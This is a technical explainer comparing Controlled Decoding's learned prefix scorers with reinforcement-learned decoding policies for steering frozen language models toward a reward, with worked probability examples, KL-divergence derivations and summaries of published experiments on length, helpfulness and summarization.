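# Learned prefix scorers and reinforcement-learned decoding policies for steering frozen language models toward a reward

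## Steering a model without changing its weights

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually improve its answers by training it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each token is to come next. Another approach freezes the model, meaning its weights stay fixed, and adds a component that steers it during generation. This component reads the text so far and shifts the choice of the next token toward responses that earn a high reward, a number that measures how good a finished response is. The frozen model is called the base model.

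The added component can be a predictor or a policy. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor in advance to estimate how well an unfinished response will turn out, and used the estimates to favour some continuations over others. In *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train a small policy that adjusts how each token is drawn. They argued that this training frees the policy from some of Controlled Decoding's limits. Whether it does depends on where the reward comes from, when it arrives and what the component learns from it.

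### From a prefix to a token

A language model generates a response one token at a time from a prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the prefix. This process repeats until the rule picks a special token that ends the response.

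*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the step with a vocabulary of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is *a*. Plain sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks *b* about one time in four.

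Temperature controls how random sampling is. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002; at 2, they become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. As the temperature falls toward zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, cuts off the unlikely tokens instead. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, defined it as sampling from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.9, the example keeps *a* and *b*, drops *c*, and rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. With *p* at 0.7, only *a* is left. The set is smaller when the model is more confident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts "2 + 2 =", where "4" has 99% of the probability and is the only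 token in the set, with "I enjoy eating", where more than fifty tokens might qualify at the same *p*.

The same weights can produce quite different text depending on the decoder, and steering exploits this. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, the opening of a news story about unicorns. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, because each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. Sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense about cattle and lunch. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to make the text incoherent.

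Temperature and top-p, however, don't change how the tokens rank by probability. In the example, no setting of either makes *b* more likely than *a*, even if a response starting with *b* would turn out much better. Ranking *b* above *a* requires changing their relative scores.

### Reasons to leave the weights frozen

The most obvious reason to steer a model without changing its weights is lack of access to them. Mudgal and colleagues motivate their method with a developer who has no control over the model's internals, a situation that is becoming more common for customers of closed models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

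But a customer without access to the weights often lacks access to the decoder too. A component that reweights tokens needs the model's token probabilities, and one that sets the temperature needs a provider that accepts the setting. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 warns that setting temperature, top-p or top-k (a cutoff at a fixed number of tokens) to a non-default value returns an error. So the argument from access applies only when a provider withholds the weights but exposes probabilities or sampling controls. Anyone else who steers a frozen model could in principle retrain it, and has some other reason not to.

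Cost is one such reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues call retraining expensive and impractical at scale, and their policy network is tiny compared with the model it steers. They also point out that switching the policy off restores the original model. This is more a convenience than a unique safeguard, since a developer who retrains a model can keep a copy of the old weights.

The best argument for steering a model without changing its weights may be that one model can serve several rewards. Retraining builds a particular reward into the weights, so changing the balance between, say, helpfulness and length requires more training. Mudgal and colleagues combined separately trained predictors for different rewards at generation time, with no additional training. However, this method requires more computation each time the model generates text than a retrained model does.

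Steering also has limits. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that methods that sample candidates and choose among them depend on the base model's ability to produce good ones. If the model almost never writes a correct proof, choosing carefully among its attempts will rarely find one.

### Reward, value and distance from the base model

A rule, a checker or a learned model can supply the reward. For the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", a checker might give 1 to a response that ends in 102 and 0 to any other. Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, trained on such rewards, called verifiable rewards, for mathematics and programming problems. Mudgal and colleagues used a simple formula that gives longer responses a higher reward, and also a learned model of which replies people find helpful and harmless. The learned model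 is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what people want and can differ from it. All of these rewards are given at the end of the response, and in the formulation of Mudgal and colleagues, every token before the last one receives zero. Steering is hard because the component has to act before the response can be scored.

A rollout is a complete response sampled from a model, usually for scoring. Asking the base model for 17 × 6 ten times produces ten rollouts.

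A value function gives the expected final reward for an unfinished response, or prefix, given how the rest will be generated. Suppose the prefix is "17 × 6 = 10" and the base model goes on to reach 102 in eight rollouts out of ten. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the prefix has a value of about 0.8 under the base model. Its value would be higher under a steered model that made fewer mistakes, so a value is only meaningful if the model that finishes the text is specified.

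A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The base model is a policy, with prefixes as situations and tokens as actions. A decoding policy, the added component in the second approach, can have different kinds of actions, such as setting the temperature to 0.3 for the next token.

KL divergence measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the base model's. For a single token it is

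$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\sum_z \pi(z)\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(z)},$$

where $\pi$ is the steered distribution and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree. In the three-token example, forcing the decoder to write *a* every time costs 0.35, because the base model favoured *a* anyway. Forcing it to write *c* costs 3.35.

The component can be trained offline, on a fixed set of scored texts, or online, on texts that the current steered model produces. For offline training, a developer might collect ten thousand finished answers, score them once and train on that file. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained online. The current policy generated a summary, a formula scored it, and they periodically updated the policy before it wrote more summaries.

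The usual goal of steering is a high expected reward at a small KL divergence. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, one way to write it is

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and the steering strength $\lambda$ sets how much reward counts against staying close. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) treats a trade-off of this kind as the canonical objective for the field. The three tokens show how it behaves. Suppose that responses starting with *a*, *b* and *c* earn 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 on average, and consider only the cost of choosing that opening token. The last three columns give the value of the objective at three steering strengths.

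| Choice of distribution | Expected reward | KL divergence | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the base model alone | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.05 | 8.20 |
| Swap the probabilities of *a* and *b* | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 3.16 | 13.99 |
| Always write *c* | 1.00 | 3.35 | −2.35 | 1.65 | 16.65 |

Of the three options, doing nothing scores best on the objective at a strength of 1, and the swap scores best at 5. At 20, writing *c* every time scores best, although the base model would almost never choose that token and the reward is only slightly higher than with the swap.

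Mudgal and colleagues penalize distance from the original model because they expect a model that drifts too far to get worse at everything the reward does not measure. They also use KL divergence as a rough gauge of over-optimization, in which a policy raises a flawed reward past the point where it tracks quality. They compared only policies whose KL divergence over a whole response was below 10, because policies above that show clear signs of overfitting.

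Some methods leave the KL term out of the objective. Bhardwaj et al. and Su et al. both maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to keep its own choices varied and so continue exploring. These policies are restrained instead by their small set of actions. For example, a policy that only sets the temperature cannot make the swap in the table.

### Prefix scorers and decoding policies

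A prefix scorer is a model trained to estimate a value function. As the base model generates text, the scorer estimates the reward that each possible continuation is likely to lead to, and the decoder favours those with higher estimates. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a general rule for this kind of token-level steering, in which the decoder takes each candidate token's log-probability under the base model, adds a weighted score for the text with that token attached, and applies softmax to the sums. Methods in this family differ mainly in where the score comes from. Controlled Decoding uses a scorer trained before steering begins.

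A decoding policy learns which actions to take and need not predict how the text will end. Once a response is finished, it receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to good responses more likely. Some of these policies choose sampling settings. For summarization, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a policy that sets temperature and top-p at each token. Su and colleagues built one version that picks a setting once per prompt and another that picks a temperature at every token. Other decoding policies multiply the base model's token probabilities by their own, which lets them change how candidate tokens rank, much as a prefix scorer does.

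### The contrast drawn in 2026

In March 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their sampler with Controlled Decoding in their review of related work. They acknowledged that both methods add a learned component to a frozen model, but wrote that the Controlled Decoding scorer is "trained offline to approximate a static reward function", whereas their policy learns directly through reinforcement learning. Their experiments did not test this comparison, because the baselines were greedy decoding and a fixed temperature of 0.3, neither of which uses a prefix scorer. Their argument therefore rests on how the two methods work. It contains three independent claims, and the following sections test each of them.

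One claim is that the policy receives task feedback at generation time. This could mean during online training, when the policy writes a summary and then receives its score, or during actual use, when it summarizes a new document. The second reading is a much stronger claim, because it requires a reward that is available for a new text early enough to change what the model writes.

Another claim is that the policy needs no precomputed supervision. A policy trained online doesn't need the pre-scored dataset that a prefix scorer can learn from, but it may still depend on other material prepared in advance. For example, a checker for mathematics problems needs the correct answers, and a formula that compares summaries with human-written ones needs those references. The significance of the claim depends on whether such material counts as supervision and on how much computation it takes to replace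 stored scores with fresh rollouts.

The remaining claim is that the policy does not rely on reward proxies, but "proxy" could mean two things. A prefix scorer's estimate is a proxy for the final reward, and a policy can avoid it by learning from the final reward directly. The final reward may itself be a proxy for what people want, and learning from it does not correct any difference between the two.

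## Prefix scorers and Controlled Decoding

The prefix scorer in Controlled Decoding grew out of a classifier for yes-or-no properties. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted a language model to write text with a chosen property, such as formality, without retraining the model. Sampling texts and discarding those that lack the property works in principle, but it wastes nearly every sample when the property is rare. They turned to Bayes' rule instead. If $a$ is the property and $x_i$ is the next token, then

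$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a)\;\propto\;P(a \mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) multiplies two probabilities for each candidate token. One is the base model's ordinary probability for the token. The other is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the desired property, given the prefix with that token attached. FUDGE then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

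The classifier has to predict how the text will end, which may not be apparent from the text so far. To train it, Yang and Klein labelled finished texts according to whether they had the property, cut each one off at many points and gave every resulting prefix the label of the whole text. Predicting the ending mattered in one of their tests, in which GPT-2 Medium had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "fear" with a second line of exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty" before the rhyme "clear", so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. Writing "clear" immediately would have left the line too short.

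FUDGE was tested on writing the second line of the closing couplet in each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. A rule-based checker accepted 44% of its lines for rhyme, meter and sentence ending, compared with 21% from a fine-tuned version of the model and none from the base model. The checker's standards were narrow, since it accepted only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. In a test of topic control, human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of the base model's. The gains were smaller in translation from informal Spanish into formal English, where a separate classifier's average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51. A pipeline that translated first and then rewrote the result in a formal style scored 0.96 but lost much of the original meaning.

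People still use the method for properties like these. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) reports that FUDGE controlled the difficulty of a chatbot's language better than the other methods tested, although fluency fell sharply when the steering weight exceeded 0.9. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), a classifier of the same kind lowers the probability of words that would push a headline toward clickbait.

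FUDGE handles properties that a text either has or lacks, and Bayes' rule fixes how strongly it steers. Yang and Klein noted that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would change the strength, but they did not do this because the result would no longer follow from the rule. Controlled Decoding allows any numerical reward and makes the strength adjustable because it starts from the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues presented an early version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and the final one at ICML 2024. They treated FUDGE as a competing method in the early version and as one of two ways to train the scorer in the final one.

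### The value and the steered distribution

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y^t$ the first $t$ tokens of the response. Controlled Decoding uses the value

$$V(x,y^t)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

the expected reward of the finished response $y$ when the base model writes everything after $y^t$. This is the quantity that came to 0.8 for "17 × 6 = 10". In use, of course, the steered model writes the rest, and whether that makes this the wrong value to learn is a question for later.

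At each step, the decoder needs a distribution $\pi$ over the next token. Write $V(z)$ for the value of the prefix with token $z$ attached. Mudgal and colleagues choose $\pi$ to maximize

$$\lambda\Big(\sum_z \pi(z)V(z)-V(x,y^t)\Big)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The expression in brackets is the advantage, which is the extra reward to expect if $\pi$ picks one token and the base model writes the rest, compared with letting the base model write everything. It is zero if $\pi$ is the base model itself. Since $V(x,y^t)$ does not depend on $\pi$, it has no effect on which distribution is best and can be dropped. The remaining terms combine into a single sum:

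$$\lambda\sum_z \pi(z)V(z)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\sum_z \pi(z)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,e^{\lambda V(z)}}{\pi(z)}.$$

The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_z \pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,e^{\lambda V(z)}$, gives a distribution $\pi^*$, and the sum becomes

$$\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

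$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ either, and a KL divergence is never negative. The maximum therefore comes when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best distribution for the next token is

$$\pi^*(z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,e^{\lambda V(z)}.$$

This is the general rule for token-level steering, with $\lambda V(z)$ as the weighted score.

Suppose there are three candidate tokens, and the steering strength $\lambda$ is 2.

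| Token | Base probability | Value | Base probability × exp(2 × value) | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.298 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.485 |
| *c* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.445 | 0.217 |

The products add up to 2.052, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Token *b* becomes more likely than *a*, which no temperature setting could achieve. The expected reward rises from 0.31 to 0.41, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.097 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Twice the expected reward, minus the divergence, is 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the unchanged base model and about zero for always writing *b*. At a strength of 10, *b* gets 91% of the probability, the expected reward reaches 0.58 and the divergence grows to 0.89.

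Only differences between values matter, because adding 0.3 to all three would multiply every product by the same factor, which the division would cancel. A scorer that overestimates every candidate by the same amount therefore steers as well as an accurate one. If a scorer gives every candidate nearly the same value, it barely changes the model's probabilities.

FUDGE would steer differently in this example. If the reward is 1 for a text with the property and 0 otherwise, the values are the probabilities that FUDGE needs. FUDGE multiplies the language model's probabilities by them directly, which gives steered probabilities of 0.16, 0.58 and 0.26. It would also rule out a token with no chance of leading to the property, whereas Controlled Decoding would only make that token less likely relative to the others.

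### Two ways to train the scorer

The formula requires the true values, which are unknown. Mudgal and colleagues therefore train a transformer, the prefix scorer $V_\theta$, to approximate them, using either of two loss functions.

The first, CD-FUDGE, carries over the earlier method's labelling scheme. The base model writes a complete response, the reward function scores it, and every prefix of the response gets that score as its target:

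$$\ell_{\text{FUDGE}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(x,y^t)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

A single rollout gives a poor estimate of the value of its prefixes. If the base model continues "17 × 6 = 10" to a wrong answer, the target for that prefix is 0, although its value is 0.8. But if eight of ten rollouts from this prefix reach the right answer, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average target, 0.8. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, as long as the rollouts come from the base model, the gradient of this loss is on average the same as if the scorer were trained on the true values. The gradient is still noisy, but more rollouts reduce the noise.

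The second loss, CD-Q, takes its targets from the scorer's own predictions one token ahead. For an unfinished response, the target is

$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,V_\theta(x,y^t,z),$$

the average predicted value over possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For a finished response, it is the actual reward. The loss is again the squared difference between prediction and target, with the target held fixed during each update. In the three-token example, the target for the prefix would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.31. CD-FUDGE would instead use the final reward of whichever continuation the base model happened to write.

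In CD-Q, information about the reward enters at the last token and spreads to earlier tokens over many updates. The idea comes from deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games in 2013. Because the target averages over the tokens the base model might write next, the scorer can be trained on other people's responses, provided that those responses can be scored and the base model is available to supply next-token probabilities. The weakness is that the targets are only as good as the scorer, which starts out untrained. In the early version of the paper, Mudgal and colleagues suggested starting with FUDGE's targets and switching to CD-Q's later.

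Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, criticized giving every prefix the same final reward. They found that scorers trained this way tend to predict nearly the same value for every token, especially after the first few positions. Their alternative loss requires only that the average prediction over a response match the reward, so individual predictions can differ. They tried both losses on two small models, steering every token. A separate reward model scored the responses to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, with higher scores being better.

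| Training of the scorer | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Every prediction matches the reward | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Average prediction matches the reward | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

The new loss did better in all four cases. But this doesn't show that CD-FUDGE's targets are wrong in principle, because Hu and colleagues trained on responses from existing datasets, and the proof about CD-FUDGE applies only to the base model's own rollouts. The new loss also no longer trains the scorer to estimate the expected reward, which is the value defined by the formula above. For example, suppose a two-token response has a value of 0.5 after the first token and a final reward of 1. The correct predictions, 0.5 and 1, average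 0.75, so the loss penalizes them. Predictions of 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1, would have a lower loss. The resulting scorer may well rank tokens better, even though its predictions are not accurate values.

### Choosing tokens or choosing blocks

Tokenwise sampling draws every token from the steered distribution, so the scorer has to rate candidates at each step. Rating an entire vocabulary takes a lot of compute, so implementations often rate only the most likely candidates. Yang and Klein kept the top 200. Hu and colleagues also skipped steps where the base model was confident about the next token. They report that steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave a better trade-off than steering all of them, which suggests that many interventions in ordinary tokenwise steering do little good.

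Blockwise sampling instead uses the same scorer to choose among blocks of tokens. The base model generates *K* alternative continuations of *M* tokens each, the scorer rates the prefix with each continuation attached, and the decoder keeps the continuation with the highest rating. The process repeats from the end of the chosen block. Mudgal and colleagues mostly used blocks of 32 tokens. If a block is long enough to hold the whole response, the method becomes best-of-*K*, a common technique that samples *K* complete responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

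There is no $\lambda$ in blockwise sampling. A larger *K* or a smaller *M* makes the steering stronger. The method also doesn't need the base model's token probabilities, only the ability to sample continuations from a given prefix, so it asks for less access than tokenwise sampling does. (Training the scorer with CD-Q still requires the probabilities.)

The usual estimate of how far best-of-*K* moves from the base model is

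$$\log K-\frac{K-1}{K},$$

which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows to be an upper bound on the KL divergence. It gives 0.96 nats for *K* = 6 and 2.93 for *K* = 50. In blockwise sampling, the bound applies to each block and the blocks add up. A response of 96 tokens, written in three blocks with six candidates each, can therefore move up to 2.88 nats from the base model, about as far as best-of-50.

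Choosing several times makes better use of a small *K* than choosing once. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the simplest case, in which each symbol in a sequence has its own independent reward. Suppose we toss four fair coins and each head has a reward of 1. Tossing all four coins twice and keeping the better set gives 2.55 heads on average. Tossing each coin twice and keeping the better toss gives 3 with the same number of tosses, but it also moves the results further from those of a fair coin. Text is harder because the reward of a block depends on what follows it. The decoder has to rely on the scorer's prediction, and choosing several times has less of an advantage if that prediction is poor.

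### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Mudgal and colleagues tested these methods on PaLM 2-XXS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family, which they used both as the base model and as the starting point for the scorers. They compared methods by plotting either reward or the rate at which a judge preferred the steered response to the base model's, against KL divergence.

The experiments compared prefix scorers with best-of-*K* and with three methods that change the model's weights. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model on its own scored responses. DPO and IPO train it on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. "Reinforcement learning" in these comparisons means a fine-tuned model, so the results do not show how a prefix scorer compares with a learned policy that steers a frozen model, such as the sampler of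 Bhardwaj and colleagues.

The cleanest test used response length as the reward, which can be measured exactly without a learned judge. Blockwise CD-Q with *K* = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Tokenwise steering with either scorer also beat PPO, DPO and IPO. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q, and Mudgal and colleagues suspected that its scorer was noisy. When they had both scorers predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. Length is a favourable case for a prefix scorer, however, because a response that has reached 200 tokens already has most of its reward. When the reward is the quality of advice, a polite opening gives little indication of whether the rest will be any good.

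Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the reward, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the responses. Tokenwise steering improved them little with either scorer. Blockwise steering improved them much more and clearly beat PPO and IPO, but it did not match best-of-*K* with either scorer. On summarization of Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q also did better than IPO and worse than best-of-*K*.

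Part of the explanation may be that the scorers were not very accurate. Mudgal and colleagues gave them pairs of finished responses from a test set and measured how often they gave the higher score to the response people preferred. CD-FUDGE did so 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, compared with 70.9% for the reward model that had supplied their training signal and 50% for guessing. The test was also easier than actual use, where the scorers have to judge unfinished responses. CD-Q had predicted length with less noise than CD-FUDGE, but it was hardly better at predicting human preferences. In the early version of the paper, where the reward was safety alone, Mudgal and colleagues also suspected over-optimization, because tokenwise steering scored better under the reward model that guided it than under an independent one.

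The weak tokenwise result does not seem to hold in general. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, tokenwise steering with a scorer trained on FUDGE-style targets raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on harmful requests from −6.47 to 12.99. The models, training data and reward model all differed from those of 2024, so it is hard to say which of them made the difference. (The judge in the later study also came from the same series of reward models as the one used in training, which may have flattered the results.)

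Shorter blocks can earn more reward for the same number of candidates, *K*, but less for the same KL divergence from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues (2024) found that blocks shorter than 32 tokens generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They did not try longer blocks, because the savings over best-of-*K* would disappear. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, trained scorers with the CD-FUDGE loss for Gemma 2 2B and found that win rates fell as blocks grew from 16 to 64 and then 256 tokens. But they compared block sizes at a fixed *K*, where shorter blocks mean more choices and a larger move away from the base model. On a second dataset, they got the best results at 16 and 32 tokens, and suggested that the scorer distinguishes poorly between very short blocks.

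The same distinction affects the comparison with best-of-*K*. Son and colleagues measured how often a steered response beat the base model's on whichever was worse, its helpfulness or its harmlessness, with GPT-4o as the judge. Blockwise steering with two evenly weighted scorers and 16 candidates won 57.6% of the time, and best-of-16 with the evenly weighted reward models themselves won 57%. With equal numbers of candidates, the scorers did about as well as the reward models they approximate. But the bound on the KL divergence was 28 nats for the blockwise method and 1.8 for best-of-16, so a comparison at equal divergence could give a quite different result.

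### Comparisons with fine-tuned models

Blockwise sampling generates *K* continuations for each one it keeps, while a fine-tuned model generates a single response. To make the comparison fairer, Mudgal and colleagues applied best-of-*K* to the DPO model's responses, giving it the same budget. With length as the reward and *K* set to 4, 8 or 16, blockwise CD-Q still outperformed the DPO model, and its lead grew with *K*.

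They also used the CD-Q scorer on the DPO model without retraining the scorer. For helpfulness and harmlessness, eight candidates per block then did about as well as 32 on the original model, because fine-tuning had made good candidates more common. The total KL divergence was about 5, roughly half from DPO and half from the decoding. At *K* = 4, however, using the scorer on the DPO model was no better than using best-of-4, which simply ranks finished responses.

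In a later test, a prefix scorer did worse than both IPO and DPO. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, trained a FUDGE-style scorer to steer a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in multi-turn dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the steered responses to the base model's 64.9% of the time, compared with 66.6% for IPO and 72.5% for DPO. DPO also scored higher on the reward model, levelling off at about 1.65, against 1.3 for the FUDGE-style scorer. Two differences from the 2024 test could each explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues' scorer had only about 1 billion parameters, whereas the 2024 scorer was the same size as its base model, and they used a version of DPO that learns from newly sampled responses. Another scorer, which they retrained on text generated under its own guidance, reached 77.5%, so the FUDGE-style scorer's result is stronger evidence against how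 it was trained than against steering with a scorer.

Unlike fine-tuning, Controlled Decoding allows rewards to be combined at generation time. Mudgal and colleagues used this when they found that steering toward helpfulness and harmlessness also made responses longer. They added the length scorer with a negative weight, which brought the length back to normal but reduced the gain in win rate.

### Moving a scorer to another base model

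A prefix scorer learns how responses tend to end when one particular model writes them. Its values should in theory be wrong for a better model, which might recover from an opening that the original would have continued badly. Mudgal and colleagues nevertheless used scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS to steer PaLM 2-S toward longer responses and PaLM 2-XS toward helpful and harmless ones. In both cases CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-*K*.

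Liu and colleagues found the same in another model family. They trained a scorer on responses from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and used it for a blockwise search with models of three sizes. The average reward rose by 11.5 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 11.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 12.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

These results make sense if the scorer mostly needs to rank the candidates correctly. A stronger model may raise the value of every continuation, but if it raises them by similar amounts, the differences between them barely change, and neither does the steering. The evidence covers only transfers between models in the same family, which presumably write in similar ways. Tokenwise steering also requires the new model to divide text into the same tokens as the old one, as Yang and Klein had already noted for FUDGE.

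## Policies that choose the sampling settings

A sampling-settings policy adjusts how randomly the decoder draws tokens. Unlike a prefix scorer, it doesn't favour particular tokens. For example, it might set a temperature of 0.2 in the middle of a calculation and 1.0 where a proof could start in several ways. No dataset lists the right temperature for each token, so the policy is trained with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished response.

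### Decoding as a decision process

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent observes a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and sometimes to a reward. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat each token as a step and each summary as an episode, which ends when the model produces its end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The agent is a small policy network, and the frozen base model is part of the environment.

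The policy's state combines the average of the base model's final hidden states (the internal vectors from which it computes token scores), the 50 highest token scores, the length of the prefix, and the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. The base model already computes most of this, so the policy doesn't require an extra pass through the model.

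The action is a pair of settings, a temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and a top-p between 0.8 and 1.0. The policy network has two layers and a hidden size of 256, and it outputs a normal distribution for each setting. The decoder draws a number from each distribution, maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and rescales that value to the setting's permitted range. Draws of zero give a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The decoder then samples a token at those settings and adds it to the prefix, which changes the state for every later decision.

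The reward is a score for the finished summary. Its largest component is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the finished summary. Smaller components concern length, coverage of the source, repetition and whether the summary ends with proper punctuation. Bhardwaj and colleagues rescale the total to between 0 and 1.

### How PPO trains the policy

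Bhardwaj and colleagues train the policy with PPO, which was also a fine-tuning baseline for Controlled Decoding. Here, PPO updates only the small network. It alternates between generating responses with the current policy and adjusting the network to favour actions that led to higher rewards.

For each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, PPO estimates an advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the response turned out than expected from that state. It also computes a ratio,

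$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which compares how likely the action is under the adjusted network and under the network that originally chose it. PPO then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

This study sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2.

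Suppose a temperature of 0.4 led to a better summary than expected, with an advantage of 0.3. Making that choice 10% more likely raises the expression from 0.30 to 0.33, and making it 20% more likely raises it to 0.36. Increasing the probability further leaves it at 0.36. If the advantage is −0.3 instead, the expression stops improving once the choice is 20% less likely. Clipping prevents a few lucky or unlucky summaries from changing the policy drastically, which is a danger here because each run used only 100 prompts.

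PPO needs an expected score to compare each summary's actual score against, so it trains a value estimate alongside the policy. As before, this estimates a value function, but for text finished by the current policy rather than the unsteered base model. Bhardwaj and colleagues use it to compute advantages with generalized advantage estimation, a standard technique that gives less weight to prediction errors many tokens later. At their settings, the weight falls by about 6% per token, so an error in predicting the final score counts only about 0.2% as much for a choice made 100 tokens before the last one as for the last one.

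Early choices therefore get most of their feedback from changes in the value estimate, not directly from the score. This makes the method more similar to Controlled Decoding, since both learn to predict rewards from unfinished text. But Controlled Decoding still uses its prefix scorer to guide the decoder after training, when PPO's value estimate is no longer needed.

### Results on summarization

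Bhardwaj and colleagues trained policies for two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on how-to articles from WikiHow, scientific papers from arXiv, and book chapters from BookSum. The table gives each method's average reward. The last column is the relative change in the policy's reward between the first and last evaluations during training.

| Model and dataset | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Learned policy | Change during training |
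|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, WikiHow | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.390 | +22.9% |
| Granite, arXiv | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | −4.4% |
| Granite, BookSum | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.277 | +22.1% |
| Qwen, WikiHow | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.204 | −43.6% |
| Qwen, arXiv | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.226 | +54.1% |
| Qwen, BookSum | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.147 | +57.1% |

The policy scored highest in all six runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues report gains over greedy decoding of up to 950%, but that figure comes from the last row, where greedy decoding scored close to zero. The percentages also depend on where the rescaling put zero. In absolute terms, the policy beat the fixed temperature by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

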